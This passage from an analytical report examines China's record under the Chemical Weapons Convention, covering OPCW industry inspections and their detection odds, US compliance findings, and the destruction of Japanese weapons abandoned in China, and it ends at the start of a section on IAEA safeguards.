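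Outsiders cannot settle this because the inspection reports are confidential, and China is not unusual in keeping them confidential. NACWC's *Verification*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, describes the procedure. The inspectors draft their preliminary findings, representatives of the plant and the national authority review them, and the team leader and a national official sign them. The final report follows within ten days for comments, and India treats both documents as highly protected. They contain the company's production figures and processes, so secrecy has a commercial purpose as well as a diplomatic one.

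China's own statements are the only public evidence for three of its claims: that no inspection left an issue open, that every report confirmed its compliance, and that inspection teams "have spoken highly of China's efforts". The OPCW could contradict a false claim in private, and other members might hear of it. That gives China some reason not to invent a clean record, but it is a much weaker check than publishing the inspection reports would be.

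The inspections also produce less physical evidence than one might expect from the number of visits. Inspectors took samples for chemical analysis at only six industrial sites in 2024, down from 11 in 2015.

### China's proposals of 2023

The members of the CWC review how it is working about every five years. For the 2023 review conference, China (2023) submitted a position paper on industry inspections. The paper is largely about errors, and it is the fullest public account of what China wants from these inspections.

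China lists the items that states most often get wrong, going by the OPCW's own findings. They are:

- the main activities at a plant;
- how much of a Schedule 2 chemical a plant could produce;
- the product group codes for unlisted organic chemicals;
- the approximate number of units at a site that make such chemicals, including those with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

These are mostly classification errors. The firm in Jiangsu could report its output honestly and still choose the wrong code, or not realise that phosphorus lowers its threshold from 200 tonnes to 30. To reduce such errors, China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 unlisted organic chemicals in 2018, checked it with OPCW staff and published it in 2019 for anyone to download. Each entry gives the chemical's names, standard registry number, product code, structure and main use, and whether it contains one of the three elements.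 China suggested that the OPCW build a similar database for all members.

The catalogue is the best evidence for reading the paper as cooperative. It makes declarations more accurate, and it should also make them more complete, because small firms can learn from it that their products are covered. Other countries can use it for free. China also had its own good reasons to make it, since about 85 percent of the plants it declared in 2015 were in this class and every wrong code means extra work for officials. China probably wanted both to help others and to save its officials work, and members with smaller industries benefit either way.

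China takes a similar position on trade. When one member exports a listed chemical to another, both report it to the OPCW, and the two figures should match but often don't. China attributes this to different ways of collecting customs data, and says that expert meetings at the OPCW reached the same conclusion and ruled out neglect or deliberate falsehood. A cargo that leaves one country in December and arrives in another in January can appear under different years in their reports, and a port on the way may be mistaken for the final destination. China wants common rules for such cases.

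This explanation is plausible for most discrepancies, but also convenient. Matching trade figures is one of the few checks that do not start from a list of declared plants. If a Chinese importer that had declared nothing bought thiodiglycol from Germany, the German export figure could reveal the purchase. Clearer rules would remove the innocent mismatches and make the suspicious ones easier to see, so on this point China's proposal would strengthen the check. But the paper gives no figures for discrepancies in China's trade.

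#### Inspections during the pandemic

China says it showed "maximum flexibility" during the COVID-19 pandemic. It let inspectors work for two consecutive weeks, arranged long trips that covered Schedule 2 plants in several provinces, opened five temporary points of entry and received teams during public holidays. These concessions saved the OPCW time and money.

China received 15 industry inspections in 2022, after agreeing a temporary arrangement with the OPCW early that year. That leaves 60 for 2018 to 2021. If China had about as many inspections in each of 2018 and 2019 as it did in 2016, only about four took place in 2020 and 2021 together. This is an estimate, because China's position paper does not give yearly figures. By comparison, India received seven inspections in 2020, ten in 2021 and 22 in 2022.

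In 2022, China had 14 inspections at Schedule 2 sites, one at a Schedule 1 site and none at plants making Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. In India, inspectors visited 17 such plants. China's measures therefore helped clear a backlog that its closed borders had helped create. The delay looks like part of a general policy on foreign visitors, and inspections resumed in every class at the start of 2023, but it shows that access can depend on domestic policy even under a legally binding treaty.

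#### Fewer repeat visits

China's most self-interested request is for the OPCW to review the risk of plants handling a group of Schedule 2 chemicals known as 2B04, and to reinspect those plants less often. These phosphorus compounds include both ingredients of nerve agents and flame retardants used in construction and textiles. Demand for the phosphorus flame retardants has grown because older ones containing chlorine or bromine raise health and environmental concerns. Plants handling 2B04 chemicals now make up 60 to 70 percent of all declared Schedule 2 plants.

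The case for this is reasonable. Inspectors visited 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 plants open to inspection in 2024, so at that rate the average plant would wait five or six years between visits. If most of those visits are to makers of flame retardants, riskier plants wait longer. China also accepts a version of the principle that risk should decide where inspectors go, and suggests that inspectors with equipment for chemical analysis visit the higher-risk Schedule 2 plants first.

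But China would also gain more than most, because visits to Schedule 2 plants fall outside the yearly limit of 20 and are the part of its inspection load that new rules could reduce most easily. Not all 2B04 chemicals are harmless in practice. Inspectors found one at a Syrian military research centre in 2018, and when they returned in November 2024, Syria still had not given them enough information to close the matter. A rule that separated the flame retardants from the rest of the group would be easier to defend than one that had the whole group inspected less often.

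China also proposed that a plant making unlisted chemicals should count as uninspected again once enough years have passed since its first inspection. The OPCW gives priority to uninspected plants, but many countries are running out of them. It expected the number of countries with any left to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, which would concentrate visits in fewer countries. China's proposal would spread visits more evenly. It also makes sense because a factory can change its products completely in ten years.

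The other suggestion is to concentrate repeat visits on plants where the first inspection left an uncertainty or an open issue, or where output or the number of facilities has changed a lot. This is sensible risk management, but it would also mean fewer repeat visits to China, which says it has never had an open issue.

The paper proposes little that would address concerns about undeclared plants. China asks the OPCW to simplify procedures, reduce the "arbitrary discretion" of those who evaluate inspections and avoid extra burdens on industry. It also wants member states to approve any temporary measures that OPCW staff introduce. A large chemical producer with nothing to hide might ask for all of this, but so might one that wanted to limit what inspectors can do. The proposals are fairly consistent with the verification researchers' view that China cooperates with rules that are already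 strong but prefers that they not become more intrusive.

### What 75 inspections could find

Suppose that 5 percent of China's declared plants were seriously misdeclared, and that inspectors chose plants at random and always noticed the problem. Each visit would have a 95 percent chance of going to an honest plant. The chance that all 75 visits between 2018 and 2022 did so would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 75 times, or about 2 percent. The chance of finding at least one bad plant is the remainder:

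1 − 0.95^75 ≈ 98 percent

If only 1 percent of plants were misdeclared, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.99^75, or about 53 percent. The table also shows the chance if inspectors notice a serious problem only half the time, and the chance if only one of the 1,390 plants open to inspection in 2023 is bad.

| Problem | Chance of finding it if inspectors always notice | Chance if they notice half the time |
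|---|---|---|
| 5% of declared plants misdeclared (about 70) | 98% | 85% |
| 1% misdeclared (about 14) | 53% | 31% |
| One declared plant misdeclared | 5% | 3% |
| Any number of undeclared plants | 0% | 0% |

Inspections on this scale are therefore good at detecting widespread false reporting. If China's statement about its clean record is accurate, it is very unlikely that China routinely misdeclares plants. But the inspections are poor at detecting one or two misdeclared plants, which matter most for weapons because a secret programme might need no more than that.

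Sites are not selected purely at random, which changes the numbers in both directions. The 15 inspections in 2022 were all at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, which the OPCW chooses by risk and revisits regularly, so at most 60 of the 75 inspections could have been random draws from the rest of the industry. With 60 draws, the chance of finding a problem that affected 1 percent of plants drops from 53 percent to about 45 percent.

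The OPCW uses a weighted lottery to choose which makers of unlisted chemicals to inspect. It scores each plant for relevance, roughly how useful it could be for making weapons, and divides a country's uninspected plants into thirds by score. About 70 percent of inspections come from the top third. In the plan for 2022, 40 percent of visits were to high-scoring plants, which made up 22 percent of those available for inspection. The targeting is fairly coarse, because the score makes little difference to a plant's chances of inspection within each third.

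This weighting helps if a misdeclared plant's declaration looks suspicious. But the score depends on what the state has declared, so a government that described a worrying plant as a routine one would also make an inspection less likely. The method is better at catching careless firms than a government that knows how the scoring works.

The lottery that selects plants for inspection includes only declared plants, so no weighting can make it select an undeclared one. A government that wanted to make chemical weapons in secret would therefore do better to leave its plant undeclared than to declare it with false figures.

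## China's own chemical weapons past and military chemical research

China has declared both factories and military chemical work to the OPCW. When it joined the CWC, it admitted that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme, and it files yearly declarations on an army institute that makes small amounts of warfare agents for defensive research. The sceptics' premise that China leaves out military matters is therefore too broad for chemicals. It is harder to tell whether China declared everything it should have. The United States, its main public accuser, thought in 2003 that it had not, but in 2011 thought that China's account of its past was accurate. Since 2021 the United States has complained about research that the declaration rules barely cover.

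### What China declared on joining

Under the CWC, a state's initial declaration must cover its former weapons plants and any chemical weapons it has sent to or received from another country since 1 January 1946. It must also cover any site used since that date "primarily for development of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text on the OPCW's *Article III* page. Because of the word "primarily", an institute that worked mostly on gas masks and only a little on weapons could fall outside this duty.

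According to the *China Chemical Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, China declared in 1997 that it had dismantled a small offensive chemical weapons programme. It also declared small-scale plants for making warfare agents, which "have since been verifiably destroyed".

The profile does not give the number of plants, and the United Nations gives only world totals. Fourteen states had declared 97 former production facilities, and by the end of 2018 they had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses. All 14 destroyed at least one plant and only five converted any, which fits the account of China's plants. The OPCW still regularly inspects former production facilities.

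It is less clear how much of the destruction inspectors saw. Zhu (2019), a Chinese legal scholar, wrote in *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that China told the OPCW it had destroyed all its chemical weapon facilities before ratifying the treaty. If so, inspectors arrived after the destruction and could confirm that a plant no longer existed, but they would have depended on Chinese records to learn what it had made and where the product went. China declared no stockpile of its own, so it must have used up, destroyed or given away whatever it had produced. France and the United Kingdom also declared former plants but no current stockpile, so this is not suspicious in itself.

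The sources also disagree about dates. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says China declared the plants in 1997, while the State Department dates China's "initial declarations" to 1998. China says it filed its first declaration on abandoned Japanese weapons in May 1997, so it may have submitted different parts at different times. If it declared its own programme in 1998, it missed the deadline of the end of May 1997.

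The declaration is confidential, including which agents China made, how much, where and until when. China rarely discusses the subject in public. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) describes the country as a victim of chemical weapons and leaves out its own programme.

China's admission that it once had an offensive programme is some evidence of good faith, since a government that wanted only to look innocent would have said nothing. But the admission did China little harm, because the programme was small and had already ended, and only the OPCW and other members would see the details. Lying was also risky, since an inspector or a defector might have exposed it.

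### The army institute and the yearly defence report

The CWC allows defensive research, some of which requires real poison, because an army cannot be sure that a mask stops sarin without testing it against sarin. A state may therefore make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals at one main site, the "single small-scale facility", and up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes at one other site. It must declare both, and the OPCW inspects them.

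China's two sites belong to the army's Institute of Chemical Defence in Beijing. In March 2015 China declared what the small-scale facility and a 10 kg laboratory had produced in 2014, and that September it declared its 2016 plans for both, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. It filed the same two types of declaration a year later.

In July 2016, China told the OPCW that it would close and dismantle the small-scale facility for safety reasons, according to 国家履行《禁止化学武器公约》工作办公室, the national office for the treaty. But the foreign ministry reports that the OPCW made a technical visit to the institute's small-scale facility in June 2019. China may have built a replacement or postponed the closure. The OPCW presumably knows which, since it received the declaration and made the visit.

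China also sends the OPCW a yearly report on its national programme for protection against chemical weapons. The CWC legally requires this report, whereas the reports on biological defence are only politically binding. The foreign ministry says that China has filed it every year since 2002, which implies that it filed none in the treaty's first years. The delay may be because the treaty left members to agree on the procedure later. The reports are not public, and the CWC provides no routine inspections to check them, so they are much weaker evidence than the declarations on the two laboratories, which inspectors can compare with production records and equipment.

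Foreigners have had some other contact with this part of the army. The institute hosted OPCW training courses in 2008, 2012 and 2014. The OPCW has also approved one of the institute's laboratories, and another at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, to analyse samples from inspections. Both take regular OPCW tests to keep that approval. These contacts are not inspections, since trainees see what their hosts choose to show them, but the OPCW does rely for some of its expertise on the kind of military laboratory that worries the United States.

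These laboratories are among the few sensitive military sites subject to strong checks. China's record there looks fairly good, which favours the verification researchers' view that rules and inspections matter more than whether a subject is military. The evidence is limited, though, because chemical weapons had lost much of their military value by the 1990s. China therefore gave up less by declaring this work than it would by declaring, say, the location of its nuclear warheads.

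### American findings from 1999 to 2018

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012), the Pentagon told Congress in March 1999 that China was believed to have an advanced chemical warfare programme and the full range of traditional agents, with rockets, bombs and missiles to deliver them. The State Department made a similar claim in 2003, then retreated from it over the next eight years.

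| Date | American statement | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | China is believed to have an advanced programme and an inventory of agents | Allegation |
| June 2003 | China has an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly a stockpile | Conduct "inconsistent with the CWC" |
| August 2005 | China has not acknowledged past transfers of chemical weapons, and may not have declared all its facilities | Violation over transfers; doubt over facilities |
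| July 2010 | The United States cannot confirm that China fully declared its past production, disposal and transfers | Unresolved concern |
| August 2011 | China's declaration of its historical programme is accurate | Past production and disposal cleared |
| March 2012 | No Chinese compliance issue listed | No finding |
| April 2018 | Iran, Russia and Syria not certified; China not among them | No finding |
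| 2021 to 2024 | The United States cannot certify China's compliance, because of research on drugs and toxins | Refusal to certify |

By 2005 the department thought China could mobilise industry to make chemical weapons, but the department no longer had enough information to judge whether China had an offensive research programme. The 2010 report added a spill at a pharmaceutical factory of nitrogen mustard 2, a Schedule 1 blister agent that doctors have also used against cancer. Even if the factory made it only briefly, as a step towards another product, China should have declared it. The case is more worrying for civil declarations than for military ones, because an accident revealed the chemical.

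The department reversed its position in 2011. In a passage that the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes, it judged that China had made "an accurate declaration" about its old programme, covering the production and "disposition" of agents. That is hard to reconcile with the 2003 assessment that China might have a stockpile. The simplest explanation is that the earlier claims were wrong or too confident, though China may have corrected its declaration in private, or the United States may have obtained better information. The quoted passage does not mention the alleged transfers, unless "disposition" includes them.

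The 2011 assessment is better evidence about China than China's absence from the 2012 report. The U.S. State Department publishes its findings in two yearly reports, one on arms control in general and one on the CWC, so a country missing from one may appear in the other. The 2025 general report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, has no country entries under the CWC.

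China denied the accusations throughout. In March 2002 its foreign ministry said that China had no chemical weapons and strictly observed the treaty. In September 2006 it rejected testimony by American officials the day after they gave it. The American assessment of 2011 largely supports China's position on the historical programme.

### The concern since 2021

The newer concern is pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs such as the opioid fentanyl that could incapacitate or kill people if sprayed into the air. Russian forces used fentanyl derivatives to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre in 2002. The State Department also worries about Chinese military research on toxins, including marine toxins, which it raises again in its complaints about China's biological reports.

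Condition (10)(C) of the US Senate's 1997 approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the president to tell the Senate each year which of the countries monitored by US intelligence are complying. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) concludes, "based on available information", that the United States "cannot certify that the PRC has met its obligations" under the treaty. It gives no confidence level, such as high or moderate, for this conclusion.

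The Washington Times (2025), paraphrasing the following year's report, wrote that China "appears to be violating" the treaty through the same kind of research. The newspaper's phrase is stronger than the official wording of 2024.

The published evidence on China's military chemical research is thin. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) states that scientists at a Chinese military institute were making and testing pharmaceutical-based agents and had expressed interest in military applications. It does not name the institute or cite a paper, and it leaves further detail to a classified version. By contrast, when the same report accuses Burma of hiding a former mustard gas plant, it includes photographs of the reactors and of workers filling a bomb. The U.S. government may have equally good evidence about China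 that it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot tell.

Better evidence about the experiments might still not settle the question, because the CWC defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or protection, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. A test of a fentanyl mist on animals could help doctors treat victims or help an army choose a weapon. Dodge and Hochberg's objection about AI models that serve both lawyers and hackers applies well here.

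Chinese declarations could also be complete and still omit this research. Fentanyl is on none of the three schedules, and a laboratory working with grams of it is far below the declaration thresholds for unlisted chemicals. Most toxins are unlisted too, although saxitoxin, a marine toxin, is in Schedule 1. The current American finding is therefore mainly about the purpose of the research, and it does not revive the claim that China's declaration of its past was false.

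In December 2021, CWC members decided by 85 votes to 10 that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not a legitimate method of law enforcement. China, Iran, Russia and Syria objected in a joint statement, arguing that the treaty lets each state choose its own law enforcement methods if the types and quantities of chemicals are suitable. In November 2023, when American officials raised the possible development of aerosolised fentanyl, China answered that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement.

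The two parts are compatible, since a state can defend a right that it does not exercise. But the answer about fentanyl covers only use by the police, while the Americans had asked about development. China could have answered more fully by describing the purpose of the institute's experiments, although few governments would do that for their military laboratories.

### An allegation, a refusal to certify and a violation

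Suppose a laboratory at a Chinese military hospital studies how a fentanyl mist spreads through a room. A newspaper or an official can allege that this is weapons research without meeting any formal standard of proof. The State Department can refuse to certify China's compliance if it knows about the experiment and cannot rule out a forbidden purpose. To find a violation, it would have to determine that the work broke the treaty, based on evidence such as orders to develop a grenade.

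The general report for 2025 makes a similar distinction. It defines a violation as conduct that the United States "has determined is contrary to" a state's obligations, and uses "compliance concern" when there is reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain. The chemical finding on China is close to a compliance concern. Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, summarised the finding as a failure to reach a conclusion.

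In the 2024 report, the United States certified four countries as non-compliant: Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria. That is more serious than a refusal to certify compliance, which can be a step towards it. In April 2018 the U.S. State Department (2018) could not certify Iran's compliance, and by November it had certified Iran as non-compliant. China's status did not change between 2021 and the 2024 report.

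### Why no one has demanded an inspection

The United States could request a challenge inspection of the military institute to resolve the dispute, but it treats such inspections as an escalation and prefers to try diplomacy first. Diplomacy with China has been slow. China postponed a virtual meeting on the treaty in 2020 for unspecified "technical reasons" and cancelled another planned for early 2022. The two sides discussed the matter in November 2023.

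The 1993 search of the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe, before the CWC took effect, is also a discouraging precedent for requesting a challenge inspection. The United States suspected that the ship was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran and kept it out of the Persian Gulf until its cargo was inspected. A joint Chinese and Saudi team found none. The shipping company demanded $12.93 million in compensation, which Washington refused, and China used the result to defend its reputation. A challenge inspection that found nothing would probably embarrass the accuser more, because the accusation would come through a formal treaty procedure.

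An inspection might not resolve the current concern. Inspectors could find fentanyl, animal cages and spraying equipment without learning what the work was for. Twelve hours is also long enough to move a few grams of a drug, and the hosts would want to shield a military institute's legitimate secrets. The stockpile alleged in 2003 would have been a much better target, since shells and tanks of agent are hard to explain away. But the United States would have needed to know where to look, and naming a site might have exposed its source.

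The treaty also lets members send each other formal questions, which the recipient must answer. In October 2021, 45 countries sent Russia such questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The American reports of 2022 and 2024 describe only bilateral talks with China. A formal question about the purpose of the fentanyl research would carry less risk than an inspection, and other members would learn something even from an evasive answer.

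## Japanese chemical weapons abandoned in China

Nearly a quarter of the OPCW's inspections in China have concerned chemical weapons that the Japanese army buried, or dumped in rivers and lakes, before its surrender in 1945. Japan has to destroy these weapons in China at its own expense. China has shown that it can host a large and dangerous foreign operation under international inspection. This is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to an investigation of its own conduct, because the inspectors are checking on Japan.

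### Who does what

The CWC requires Japan to provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources" and China to provide "appropriate cooperation", a phrase vague enough to argue over. In a July 1999 memorandum, Japan accepted its duties and promised to destroy all the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. The two governments signed a second memorandum in 2012.

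China had wanted Japan to take on this duty. The chair of an expert panel that advises the Japanese government recalled that China would not join the CWC unless the weapons at the largest burial site, Haerbaling in Jilin province, were going to be dealt with (*第２６回遺棄化学兵器処理事業に関する有識者会議*, minutes, Cabinet Office of Japan, June 2026).

| Task | China | Japan | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Reports and secures finds | Supplies wartime records and surveys the sites that China reports | – |
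| Declaration | Declares abandoned weapons on its territory | Declares weapons that it confirms as its own | Checks the declarations |
| Excavation | Provides workers and machinery, and does some digging alone | Runs the work and pays for it | – |
| Storage and transport | Guards storehouses and organises transport | Pays | Inspects storehouses |
| Destruction | Helps choose and build the sites, and obtains explosives | Runs the plants and pays for them | Uses inspectors, recording equipment and documents |

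### One shell from Mudanjiang

In 2022 China told Japan that shells had turned up near Mudanjiang, a city in Heilongjiang province, and a team from the Japanese foreign ministry confirmed that they included abandoned chemical weapons. Japan's Cabinet Office, which runs the recovery project, began digging in July 2023. Its site-by-site report, *各地発掘・回収事業* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), records more than 1,000 shells in a single plot 20 metres square. By March 2026 workers had recovered 21,375 items at Mudanjiang.

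Specialists identify shells by their appearance. This affects how much Japan pays, because Japan is responsible only for its own chemical weapons, and the same pit can hold other munitions. Japan then declares the shell to the OPCW, and the shell goes into a guarded storehouse, which inspectors can visit to check the declaration. They inspected two storehouses, in Jiujiang and Wuhan, in April 2023.

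A convoy then takes the shell to Haerbaling, which has its own destruction plants. One type heats shells inside a chamber until they explode, and another sets them off with explosives. Since August 2023, a separate plant there has treated the waste, including contaminated liquids, packaging and shell fragments. Japan has not decided what to do with the remaining waste. It sent about 20 tonnes of waste from Nanjing to Germany as a trial, according to *移動式処理事業等* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), and is still studying whether regular shipments would be worth the cost.

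A shell found further south might go to a mobile plant instead. The newest model can heat as many as 24 shells a day and needs about 26 staff. It destroyed 3,719 items at Wuhan in 2024 and 2025, and will go next to Harbin and Taiyuan.

The OPCW (2024) counted 168 inspections of abandoned weapons in China up to September 2024. The inspectors, recording equipment and documents should make it hard for a declared shell to go missing between the storehouse and the destruction chamber. They do little to reveal shells still in the ground, just as inspections do little to reveal undeclared factories.

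### Four missed deadlines

China says Japan has missed four deadlines. The figures below come from the progress report *遺棄化学兵器処理事業の進捗状況について* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026). They are for the end of the nearest Japanese fiscal year (April to March).

| Deadline | Items destroyed by about then | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007, set by the CWC | None | Five-year extension |
| April 2012 | 35,203 | New destruction plan |
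| End of 2016 | 45,624 | New plan, approved in March 2017 |
| End of 2022 | 65,894 | Current plan, approved in October 2022 |
| End of 2027 | 149,378 by March 2026 | – |

*Statement* (Michii, 2026), a speech by Japan's ambassador to the OPCW, reports that by the end of February 2026 Japan had declared 183,133 items and destroyed 149,378 of them, about 82 percent. A month later the number recovered had risen to 183,241, and the number destroyed had not changed. Japan has carried out more than half of this destruction since April 2023. New destruction chambers with 12 times the capacity of the earlier chamber of the same type opened at Haerbaling in October 2022.

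The 82 percent covers only weapons already found, and nobody knows how many are left. The OPCW (2017) gave an estimate of 330,000 for Haerbaling alone, and the official declaration still puts the number buried there at 300,000 to 400,000. According to *ハルバ嶺事業* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), Japan now thinks the true figure is somewhat over 100,000, based on what its workers have dug up. They had recovered 100,163 by March 2026. A declaration made in good faith can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three when it covers weapons that nobody has counted.

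The OPCW's current plan, *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), gives Japan until the end of 2027 to destroy everything at Haerbaling, along with the stored weapons elsewhere that it had declared by the end of 2022. Japan intends to stop digging at Haerbaling in September 2027 and destroy the last shells there by the end of November.

That looks possible but tight. In fiscal 2025 the Haerbaling plants destroyed 30,757 items, a record. Two more seasons at that rate would be enough to destroy the 16,056 Haerbaling shells already waiting and about 45,000 more. So Japan would finish on time if the site held no more than about 145,000 shells in all and the plants took few from elsewhere. In June 2026 the panel's chair thought the work there would probably finish on schedule. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, was more doubtful about the plan as a whole in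 *两名日方人员处理日遗化武时不慎染毒 新销毁计划即将到期* (2026).

Other parts of the plan are already late. Japan was supposed to start destroying the weapons at Liaoyuan in early 2026, but it now expects to start full-scale recovery there in 2027 or later. The site has 74 tonnes of chemical agent mixed with lime, stored in two tanks since the early 1970s. Japan also missed its target of finishing excavation at Mudanjiang and two other sites by the end of 2025. Even if Japan meets the 2027 deadline, the project will continue, because the deadline does not cover weapons declared since 2022 at places other than Haerbaling.

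#### The leak of May 2026

On 26 May 2026, a corroded shell leaked during excavation at Haerbaling and contaminated two Japanese workers' arms with chemical agent. Chinese staff gave the workers first aid and took them to hospital, and the workers returned to Japan on 29 May, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2026* (2026).

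Japanese officials told the expert panel that a trace too small for the detectors had probably reached the two workers' skin as they took off their protective clothing. Because the detectors showed nothing, the workers did not wash thoroughly enough. The contractors retrained their staff on 5 and 6 June. The officials said that shells often leak but that the project had never had a serious injury. In August, Xinhua's *Japanese abandoned WWII chemical weapons continue to threaten public security in China* (2026) used the accident to accuse Japan again of withholding information about its wartime chemical warfare unit.

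### Why the work is late

In its *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023), China's Foreign Ministry blames Japan's "insufficient attention and inputs". It also complains that Japan has provided incomplete information about burial sites and left contaminated soil untreated. In March 2026, Shen Bo warned in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* that the risk of a fifth extension was growing and that Japan's inputs were still declining.

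Japan mostly blames the delays on the conditions. Its *Report on the Current Status of the ACW Project in China* (2024) describes badly corroded weapons scattered across mountains, riverbeds and cities, in a region where winter stops much of the work. At Jiamusi the weapons lie in a river up to 700 metres wide, where divers can see only a few centimetres. Japan also depends on China for construction, transport and permits. For example, it could not get land for a mobile plant at Xinzhou and moved the project to Taiyuan, so the work there will finish in 2027 instead of 2025.

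China has the better case for the early years. Japan began excavating weapons in 2000 but destroyed none until October 2010, more than three years after the original deadline. Output also jumped after the large chambers opened, which suggests that more equipment could have sped up the work sooner.

The pandemic caused a small part of the delay. Japanese staff could not enter China in 2020, so both governments suspended work on site. Haerbaling reopened in May 2021 and Harbin in 2022. Japan destroyed 5,079 items in the last year before the halt. At that pace, it would have destroyed about 8,000 more items over the next two years than it did, which is less than a tenth of the roughly 83,000 it has destroyed since March 2023.

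The complaint about declining funding is harder to support. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025) reported that, by Japan's own account, Japanese spending fell by 6.8 percent in 2025. But the Cabinet Office's accounts show that spending rose from ¥49.3 billion in fiscal 2024 to ¥58.1 billion in fiscal 2025, the highest yearly figure so far. The two figures may cover different periods or measure different things. Japan has spent about ¥587 billion in total.

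Each side also accuses the other of withholding information about where the weapons are. Japan says it gave China wartime records in 1993 and 2005, and interviews with former soldiers in 2006 and 2007. A former head of the Japanese project office told the expert panel that China probably knows more about what lies on its own territory, but rarely shared this when he asked. He is not neutral, and China may not have the information. If he is right, China lets foreigners into known sites more readily than it shares its own records with them.

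### What China's hosting shows

Seven delegations from the OPCW's Executive Council have visited since 2013, one of them by video. The latest visited from 31 August to 5 September 2026 and included the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, the council's chair and envoys from 12 countries. They saw work at Haerbaling, Dunhua and Hunchun, a city on the borders with Russia and North Korea. The Chinese military also helps host the visits, and an arms control official from the Central Military Commission took part in the 2022 video visit, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2022).

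China clearly has the staff and procedures to receive foreign teams at remote sites for years. China's *Update on the Progress Towards the Completion of Destruction of Chemical Weapons* (2020) reports that during the pandemic China moved contaminated waste from Shijiazhuang to Harbin and Haerbaling without Japanese staff, using 46 vehicles over almost 40 days. Relations with Japan worsened sharply in late 2025, partly over remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, but Japanese officials told the panel that the work was progressing steadily.

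The OPCW made no on-site inspections of abandoned weapons from the start of the pandemic until April 2023, although it inspected Haerbaling by video in 2022. Japan destroyed about 8,200 items between the restart in 2021 and March 2023, while inspectors could not attend in person. China had no obvious reason to hide Japanese shells from inspectors, so this gap makes it more likely that pandemic rules, not concealment, also caused the steep fall in industry inspections in the same period.

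The project is much less informative about China's willingness to be investigated. If inspectors find that Japan has declared too little or worked too slowly, China gains a diplomatic argument and Japan pays for the extra work. The September 2026 visit coincided with China's annual commemoration of victory over Japan. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026) presented the visitors as supporting pressure on Japan.

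China has invited other audiences for the same purpose. *Japanese delegation shocked by hazards of chemical weapons left by invading army* (Xing and Meng, 2026) reports that China recently let a group of Japanese journalists, scholars, lawyers and activists visit a burial site. In November, China released a documentary about the weapons and screened it during the yearly conference of CWC members, according to *Japan should accelerate disposal process of its abandoned chemical weapons* (China Military Online, 2026).

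Checks on the Chinese side of the project are weaker. A Chinese government office hires local contractors with Japanese money, under Chinese law, and Japan's outside reviewers have difficulty examining those contracts. One panel member reviewed the documents for the work at Mudanjiang. As far as he could tell from them, officials had followed the proper procedures, but he asked Japan to look more carefully at work the Chinese do after Japanese staff have left.

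China's position on verification also changes with the target. In his March 2026 speech, Shen asked the OPCW to strengthen its "monitoring and verification" of Japan, but objected to the OPCW team that identifies who has used chemical weapons, saying it exceeds the treaty's mandate. China can defend both positions legally, because Japan accepted a specific duty to destroy the weapons it abandoned in China. But an investigation of China would resemble that team's work more than it would resemble a visit to Haerbaling.

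## IAEA inspection of Chinese nuclear plants

China has offered 30 civil nuclear plants for inspection by the IAEA, which had two Chinese plants under safeguards in 2024. This small number breaks no rule and is largely the IAEA's doing, because the agency has little reason to spend money inspecting a state that may lawfully make nuclear weapons. The list of plants offered is better evidence of China's own choices. Most seem to be reactors, which the IAEA seldom inspects in nuclear-weapon states. The newest enrichment plants and the reprocessing plants, which matter more for weapons, seem to be missing.

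### From offer to inspection

China joined the IAEA in January 1984. In September 1985 its delegate, Zhou Ping, announced that China would offer "some of its civilian nuclear installations" for safeguards "at an appropriate time". The offer surprised other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China was then the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not submitted any plants for safeguards, and it had not yet joined the NPT. China and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement in 1988, which entered into force on 18 September 1989, according to the IAEA.

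For each plant that the IAEA selects from China's list, China supplies the design and reports changes in the stock of nuclear material, and inspectors check this information on site. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) explains how it selects plants in nuclear-weapon states. It considers:

- whether the state has promised safeguards at the plant in an agreement with someone else, such as a supplier;
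- whether inspectors would gain useful experience with new methods or equipment;
- whether it would be cheaper to check material there, before the state exports it, than in the country that receives it.

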